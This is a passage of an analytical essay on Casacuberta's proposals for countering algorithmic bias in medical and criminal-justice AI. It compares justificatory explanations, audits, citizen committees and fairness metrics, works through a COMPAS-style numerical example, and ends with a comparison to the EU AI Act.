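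During model development, the second team has trouble quantifying its concept, since it can easily record length of life but not "be able to play". Casacuberta and colleagues admit that the capabilities approach is not yet detailed enough for this, and they ask ethicists and data scientists to work out which data could legitimately represent each capability. Until they do, a model built on capabilities will probably include only what is easy to measure, and may end up much like the first team's model.

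Diagnostic programs can work less well for some groups even when the data include plenty of people from those groups. Casacuberta and colleagues cite a study by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues of programs trained on large public datasets to diagnose chest X-rays. The programs performed worst for female patients, although the data included only slightly fewer female than male patients. The Sociedad Española de Epidemiología (2026) says that algorithms for liver disease may also be right less often for women than for men. The X-ray result shows that adding more patients from a disadvantaged group may not be enough, and that developers need to keep biological data such as sex to notice the gap. It gives less support to the main proposal, because researchers found the gap by comparing results for different groups, and a statement of what the developers meant by health would probably not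 have revealed it.

Once a team releases the app, the users it chose to target also affect what it learns. An app aimed at people with obesity will seem to work well because they snore more, and their data will make it look even more precise. People with other problems go unnoticed, which can create a feedback loop.

Casacuberta and colleagues also warn that a system built on Boorse's theory may class a baby with Down syndrome as unhealthy because the condition is rare. But by their own account of the theory, a rare condition is not a disease unless a function also falls below the typical level. A related worry remains, because the theory treats any such shortfall in function as a disease, however well the person lives.

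They expect a model based on capabilities to be more complex and less accurate, but less prone to bias, and they welcome a small loss of accuracy if it brings more equity. But even a small loss can harm people. If 100 users of an app have a dangerous breathing disorder and the share it detects falls from 90 to 85 per cent, five more of them get no warning. Whether this is acceptable depends on who they are and who benefits. The expected gain in fairness is also only a conjecture, and the trouble with proxies gives some reason to doubt it.

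### Reasons invented afterwards

Teams may write these documents after making their decisions, and may invent reasons for them. Casacuberta and colleagues accept that a team's stated reasons may differ from its real ones, and that designers who work by intuition may not know their real reasons. They do not consider this a critical problem. Following the social scientist Bent Flyvbjerg, they regard a later justification as a test of whether other people can accept an intuitive decision.

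Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend a similar view more fully, without citing the 2022 proposal. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In one of their examples, a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease donates blood to get a free test. His wish for a free test explains the donation but does not justify it, because he puts other people at risk when he could have gone to his doctor. Similarly, an appeal court examines the reasons in a trial judge's opinion, even if it suspects that the judge, a former prosecutor, simply favours the police. If only the quality of the reasons matters, supplying them afterwards does no harm.

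This defends the 2022 proposal only for readers who want to know whether a design is acceptable. Casacuberta and colleagues also want readers to see the team's motivating reasons, the ones that guided its work. Suppose a team built an app to track heart rate because smartwatches record it, but later claimed to have followed Boorse's definition of health. Relying on that claim, an auditor looking for people the app fails might study those with unusual bodies and overlook those who can't afford a smartwatch. A dated statement, written when the team first defines the problem, would make it harder to invent reasons later.

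Babic and colleagues also set a higher standard. They want a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for how a system distributes benefits and harms, and that justification may depend on the system's results as well as its procedure. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and turns out to refuse Black patients four times as often as white patients. If the white patients are sicker, the rule may still be defensible. If the hospital's measure fails to detect illness in Black patients, the justification may fail, even if the hospital clearly explained what it meant by "sickest". A document about concepts can't show whether the white patients are sicker or the measure is missing illness in Black patients.

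They think even a false justification can be useful, because it commits a decision-maker to a claim that other people can attack. They also acknowledge that justifications may only placate people, and say that if that is the best argument for having one, it may be better to reconsider.

The 2022 paper reports no trial of the proposal. The snoring app is an illustration, and the paper only predicts that these documents would make bias easier to spot. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving one group of reviewers a model card and another group the same card with a statement of concepts, then counting how many real faults each group found. They could also ask the reviewers which users the app was likely to get wrong, much as Mayne and colleagues tested whether a language model's explanations helped to predict its next answer.

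### Social conditions in pandemic systems

Casacuberta also worked on two joint studies of AI systems that developers had built quickly in response to COVID-19. The first, *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (Delgado, de Manuel and colleagues, 2022), is a scoping review, which surveys what the literature on a subject covers. Casacuberta is the ninth of its ten authors. The team searched for articles that discussed bias in contact tracing, triage or the prediction of patients' risk. They identified 1,054 articles, read 134 in full and kept 16, then added four from a manual search. These 20 articles rarely considered social determinants of health in connection with triage and risk prediction, and none specifically addressed gender bias.

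The review's evidence is limited, because 13 of its 20 articles dealt only with contact tracing and just seven covered triage or risk prediction. Half of the 20 were narrative reviews, which Delgado and colleagues note can suffer from selection bias. The review covers what researchers wrote about bias, so it can't establish how biased the systems were.

In one of the articles, Carlos Sáez and colleagues used international patient records to sort COVID-19 cases into six groups by severity, age and other illnesses. Both groups with mild disease came from China, and all four with severe disease came from the Philippines. The Philippine data came from a health department tracker, while the Chinese data came mostly from reports on patients. A program trained on these groups could treat a difference in record-keeping as a difference in the disease.

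De Manuel, Delgado and colleagues published the second study, *Ethical assessments and mitigation strategies for biases in AI-systems*, in *Big Data & Society* in 2023. They state in the abstract that legal frameworks and other safeguards against bias have failed to consider social determinants adequately, but in the conclusion they say only that the safeguards risk being incomplete. They blame clinical research for still treating health as mainly biological.

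They illustrate the problem with diabetes, which makes severe COVID-19 more likely. Some African American patients in the United States believe that insulin damages the organs, and some Muslims in Canada worry that it will interfere with fasting. These beliefs can make diabetes harder to control. A triage program that ranks people by biological signs of their chance of survival could then put these patients at a disadvantage.

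Adding social data to the program would not necessarily help these patients. If poor patients die more often, a program that predicts survival will use their poverty to lower their scores. De Manuel and colleagues say it is vital to include social factors, but they also give area of residence as an example of a variable that could unjustly influence who receives scarce treatment. The two positions are compatible if hospitals use social data to find people who need help earlier, or to deliberately correct scores, which would introduce a bias in favour of disadvantaged patients. De Manuel and colleagues discuss an argument by Mirjam Pot and colleagues that a bias is good if it reduces unjust inequalities in health, and call for more research on this kind of "algorithmic affirmative action".

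De Manuel and colleagues' main practical recommendation is that developers and health policymakers bring in people from anthropology, sociology, ethics and gender studies. This is plausible, since a team of programmers might never hear about patients' fears of insulin. But they do not compare mixed teams with purely technical ones, so it is unclear how much bias the extra expertise would remove.

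Casacuberta has since written on the subject for a medical journal. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists his 2025 article on breast disease under *Revista de Senología y Patología Mamaria*. Breast imaging is a hard test of the 2022 paper's recommendation that a person make the diagnosis with a machine's help. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, reports that incorrect AI results have led radiologists to make incorrect decisions in mammography and other areas. It also warns that bias can enter at every phase of development, including the choice of research question. If a program works less well for some women, the radiologist may repeat its mistakes instead of catching them.

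## Audits, citizen committees and fairness metrics compared

Most of Casacuberta's remedies for algorithmic injustice depend on people checking machines, which is a poor safeguard when the person repeats the machine's mistakes, as a radiologist using a diagnostic program might. Computer scientists who study fairness have mostly expressed it as a number instead, called a fairness metric, and adjusted the program until the number looks acceptable.

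### Deciding what to automate

In *Bias in a feedback loop*, a CCCB Lab essay, Casacuberta calls for a public debate about which decisions to automate and proposes asking whether people can read the answer directly from data. They can do this for the maximum weight a bridge can bear, so experienced engineers can take care of that question. Deciding whether a social network's design guarantees respect for diversity ultimately calls for reasons, so a team of people must have the last word. He concedes that judges can be biased too, but they have to explain their decisions, other people can examine the explanation, and a defendant can appeal.

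Casacuberta's two examples are easy, and the decisions he worries about lie between them. In a bail hearing, data can help estimate how often similar defendants abscond, but it can't settle how much risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. Even the bridge example involves both kinds of question. Engineers can calculate the load at which the bridge would collapse, but the limit on the sign includes a safety margin, and its size depends on how much danger people will accept.

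Dellunde, Pujol and Vitrià (2023), in *Cerrando una brecha*, separate prediction from decision more carefully. Pilar Dellunde is a logician in Casacuberta's own department, and the other two work in mathematics and computer science at the Universitat de Barcelona. They point out that a program only predicts, and that somebody has to say how good or bad each possible outcome would be before a prediction can become a decision. A program that minimises its number of errors treats them all as equally bad. This makes no sense for a serious infectious disease, where a missed case can infect others and a false alarm leads to a second test. Casacuberta's test works better if one applies it to the separate parts of a decision. A program may estimate the risk of absconding, but people have to decide how bad it would be to jail someone needlessly.

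Dellunde and colleagues would also allow a machine-learning system only where no conventional program, with human-written rules, could do the job. If such a program distributes welfare payments unfairly, either the rule is objectionable or someone coded it wrongly, and both faults are comparatively easy to find. This condition could rule out machine learning in many courts. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most tools in use are older statistical formulas, and that simulations disagree on whether machine learning predicts crime any better. A simple formula can still be biased, however. Studies that tried to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it, too, is close to a simple weighted sum.

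### Auditors, committees and citizens

In *Telos*, Casacuberta predicts a new profession, the ethical auditor, who checks whether decision systems' results are really just. He is optimistic because bias is much easier to find in a program than in a person, and much easier to correct there than in a judge's mind. He doesn't specify who would pay the auditor, what records the auditor could see, which measure of justice would apply or what would follow a bad result. He also writes that statistical regularities are not enough to show whether a decision is just. If so, an auditor who looks only at results can find bias but cannot certify that a system is fair.

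Casacuberta would keep people in charge even where programs do better. He writes that some programs detect tumours in X-rays more reliably than humans, which suggests that the answer is in the data. He would still rather give these programs to radiologists, so that they have more time for research, than dismiss the radiologists to save money. He calls this a political choice, so passing the automation test evidently doesn't settle whether a machine should replace anyone.

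Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig's 2018 proposal is more concrete about access. It would open a system's code and training examples to committees of experts and ordinary citizens. However, the right to inspect a system is weaker than the right to stop it, and the citizens may not be people the system judges. A committee on bail software could consist entirely of people who have never been arrested. Committee members might also disagree. Ziosi and Pruss found that people in Chicago used the same evidence of bias to support quite different reforms.

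Casacuberta clearly gives citizens a decision only on health. In the paper on justificatory explanations, Casacuberta and colleagues argue that a system built on the capabilities approach needs public participation, with citizens deciding democratically which health problems matter most and which groups most need attention. They describe no procedure for this, and a majority could easily overlook a small group with an unusual illness. *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa* starts from a demanding idea of democracy, in which all people have an equal chance to influence the decisions that affect them. A consultation that a hospital is free to ignore would not meet this standard.

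People can also organise without being invited. Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024), in *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, mention the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that opposes predictive policing. The paper lists refusing to use AI as a legitimate option, but a committee that only reviews finished systems may never get to consider it.

### Three ways to measure fairness

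Fairness metrics make the auditor's question precise, but there are several of them. Dellunde and colleagues imagine a hiring program that may be biased against women. An auditor could check whether the program selects men and women at the same rate (demographic parity), whether the men and women it selects are equally likely to deserve the job, or whether it selects deserving men and deserving women at the same rate.

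For a risk score, the second question is about predictive value, the share of people flagged as dangerous who go on to reoffend. The third is about the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program failed to flag. Many researchers also want equal false positive rates, so that people who do not reoffend are equally likely to be flagged whatever their group.

Other metrics compare individuals. Some require similar people to get similar results, so somebody has to define "similar". Causal metrics test whether the result would have been different if the person had belonged to another group.

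ProPublica complained about COMPAS's false positives. Northpointe, the vendor, replied in 2016 that ProPublica had neglected the difference in reoffending rates between Black and white defendants, and that a high score meant much the same for both groups. Neither side had made an arithmetical mistake, and ProPublica's own figures largely support Northpointe's second point. Among the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63 per cent of those who were Black and 59 per cent of those who were white reoffended.

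An invented example shows how both could be right. Two groups have 100 defendants each, of whom 50 reoffend in group A and 20 in group B. The program has a predictive value of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent in both groups.

| Out of 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
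| Not flagged, but reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 30 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

In group A the program misses 40 per cent of the 50 reoffenders, so it catches 30. Those 30 must make up 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly. Since 50 people in the group did not reoffend, the false positive rate is 40 per cent. The same steps give 10 per cent for group B. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B, though the program is equally reliable for both groups in the two senses that Northpointe's defenders care about.

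The general relation, where *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, is:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value × (1 − false negative rate)

The last two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups, so the first factor, which is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, accounts for the whole difference. If groups reoffend at different rates, then, an imperfect program can't equalise all three measures. The conflict disappears if the rates are the same, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider highly unusual, or if the program never errs. Casacuberta imagines a program that never errs in his thought experiment. It would satisfy all three criteria, and he would still call its verdicts unjust.

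### Corrections and their costs

Developers can correct a program at three points. Before training, they can change the data, for instance by giving extra weight to women who repaid their loans if the records contain few of them. During training, they can make the program minimise its errors plus a penalty for any gap between groups. A larger penalty means a smaller gap and usually more errors. After training, they can keep the scores and set a different cut-off for each group.

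A higher cut-off for group A might flag only 20 people, of whom 15 reoffend. The false positive rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent, the same as in group B. But the program now misses 35 reoffenders in group A instead of 20, and flagged people have a 75 per cent chance of reoffending in group A and a 60 per cent chance in group B. Somebody has to decide whether sparing 15 people a false alarm is worth missing 15 more reoffenders, some of whose victims may well live in the same neighbourhood.

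European law complicates the use of separate cut-offs because it distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Aventin Casanova (2025), in *Bias and discrimination in artificial intelligence systems*, explains that direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, whatever the intention. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and it can be lawful if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate end. Separate cut-offs might remedy indirect discrimination but introduce direct discrimination, since two defendants with identical scores would be treated differently because of their ethnicity.

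The people Casacuberta calls technological solutionists have these corrections in mind when they promise that more algorithms will remove bias. He rejected that answer in 2018 because a biased system changes the world from which it later learns. Some mainstream research supports him. Alvarez and colleagues warn that uncoordinated use of fairness techniques can leave protected groups worse off, and they cite work on the long-run effects of fairness constraints. For example, a bank that lends more to a poor neighbourhood to meet a target can damage the credit records of borrowers who default.

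Casacuberta's position has since softened. In the *Telos* essay he thought bias was easier to repair in a program than in a judge, and in 2022 he and his co-authors accepted equal accuracy across groups as one aim of fairness. Equal accuracy is one of the weaker metrics because it ignores the kind of mistake a program makes. If a program's only errors are wrongly flagging 20 people in one group and wrongly clearing 20 in another group of the same size, it is equally accurate for both. COMPAS nearly meets this standard. ProPublica's error rates imply that it was right about 64 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 67 per cent for white defendants, but its mistakes tended to harm Black defendants and favour white defendants.

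### Discrimination without a verdict

Casacuberta's term "algorithmic injustice" contains a moral judgement. Dellunde and colleagues prefer a definition of discrimination without one, from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. In simplified form, discrimination means treating some people worse than others because they belong, or seem to belong, to a socially important group. Acts of that kind must also either leave members of the group worse off or be motivated by hostility or a belief that they are inferior. A tax system that takes more from the rich counts as discrimination under this definition, even if one thinks it fair. A man can suffer discrimination against women if a clerk records him as female.

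An auditor can use this definition to establish what a system does before anyone argues about whether that is wrong. The definition also shows that Casacuberta's concern extends beyond discrimination. On his view, convicting people because of their school marks would be unjust even if the marks were unrelated to any important group.

The definition does not cover indirect discrimination, where Casacuberta's work is strongest. A program that relies on postcodes treats people worse because of where they live, even if it never uses their ethnicity. Lippert-Rasmussen deals with indirect discrimination separately, and Dellunde and colleagues leave it out of their account, though they call it one of the hardest kinds of discrimination to detect in AI systems.

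Casacuberta and his co-authors don't think the choice among fairness metrics can be settled mathematically. They recommend demographic parity if the aim is to reverse an inequality that society has produced, and a metric based on predictive value or error rates if one assumes that no such inequality exists. Somebody therefore has to judge the history of the two groups before the calculation starts, and a citizen committee would be more useful for that than for reading code.

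### What each method misses

A committee that read COMPAS's questionnaire would find no question about race. It could also study the formula without noticing the gap in false positives, which appears only when somebody compares scores with outcomes for each group. A committee might even do harm by asking developers to delete sensitive data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a formula that ignores sex can overestimate women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

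Fairness metrics can also miss the effects of unequal policing. Suppose a program flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 60 in each have a new offence on record. Its predictive value is the same for both groups. But if the police catch every reoffender in the first group and only three-quarters in the second, the true numbers are 60 and 80. The program is then flagging people in the more heavily policed group at a lower level of real danger, even though the metric is equal. If the team explained in writing what it means by "crime", a reviewer could object to the definition.

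The choice of metric can also determine an audit's result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies of pretrial tools, which found that the tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, though three studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. Most of this research used predictive value, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that error rates might have led to a different assessment. Auditors may also disagree when they study the same question. Alvarez and colleagues recall an experiment in which 29 research teams used the same data to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and got widely varying results. Casacuberta's audits should therefore probably be done by more than one competing auditor.

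### How judges use risk scores

Casacuberta wants people to make the final decision because they can give reasons, but the reasons they state are not always the ones that determine their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment on bail decisions, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants. Language models can likewise leave a decisive factor out of their explanations, though a defendant can at least appeal against a judge's decision.

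The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American formula with nine factors, on a sample of 1,891. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them, and this held across sex and race. A judge who followed a recommendation was not necessarily influenced by it, since the judge may already have had the same decision in mind. For Casacuberta the result is partly reassuring, because judges did not simply obey the score, but giving them the score did not measurably improve their decisions.

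Other studies examined what happens when judges overrule a program. In Virginia, judges' departures from the recommendations led to longer sentences for Black defendants. A study of 62 judges found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The sample is small, but it suggests that the value of giving a judge the final decision depends heavily on the judge. Auditors should therefore apply fairness metrics to judges' final decisions as well as to the scores.

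Alvarez and colleagues describe a method in which the program decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to people, whereas Casacuberta divides the work by type of decision. The method saves effort, but a program can have high confidence in wrong decisions about a whole group, and then nobody would review the cases that most need a second opinion.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2018 the European Union's data protection law has restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The AI Act of 2024 goes further and, since 2 February 2025, has banned using AI to predict, solely from a profile or from personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. Casacuberta similarly objects to convicting people because of their name and postcode. The ban exempts programs that support a human assessment already based on objective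 facts linked to a crime. A tool like HART, which mostly counted past offences and advised a custody officer, might therefore be legal in the EU.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems resemble most of the proposals. These systems include many of those used in credit, hiring, education, policing and the courts.

| Proposal | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| People who can give reasons decide last | Users must assign competent people who can override the system, and those affected can ask for an explanation | A person need not make every decision |
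| Ethical auditors | Developers must examine their data for bias and assess the system before selling it | Most developers assess themselves |
| Justificatory explanations | Technical documents must record design choices and the assumptions behind them | Authorities can demand the documents, but the public generally can't |
| Citizen committees | Public bodies must assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | Consulting the affected groups is optional |
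| Fairness metrics | Instructions must report performance for particular groups where appropriate | The Act does not choose a metric |

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, for uses such as credit scoring and policing, to as late as 2 December 2027.
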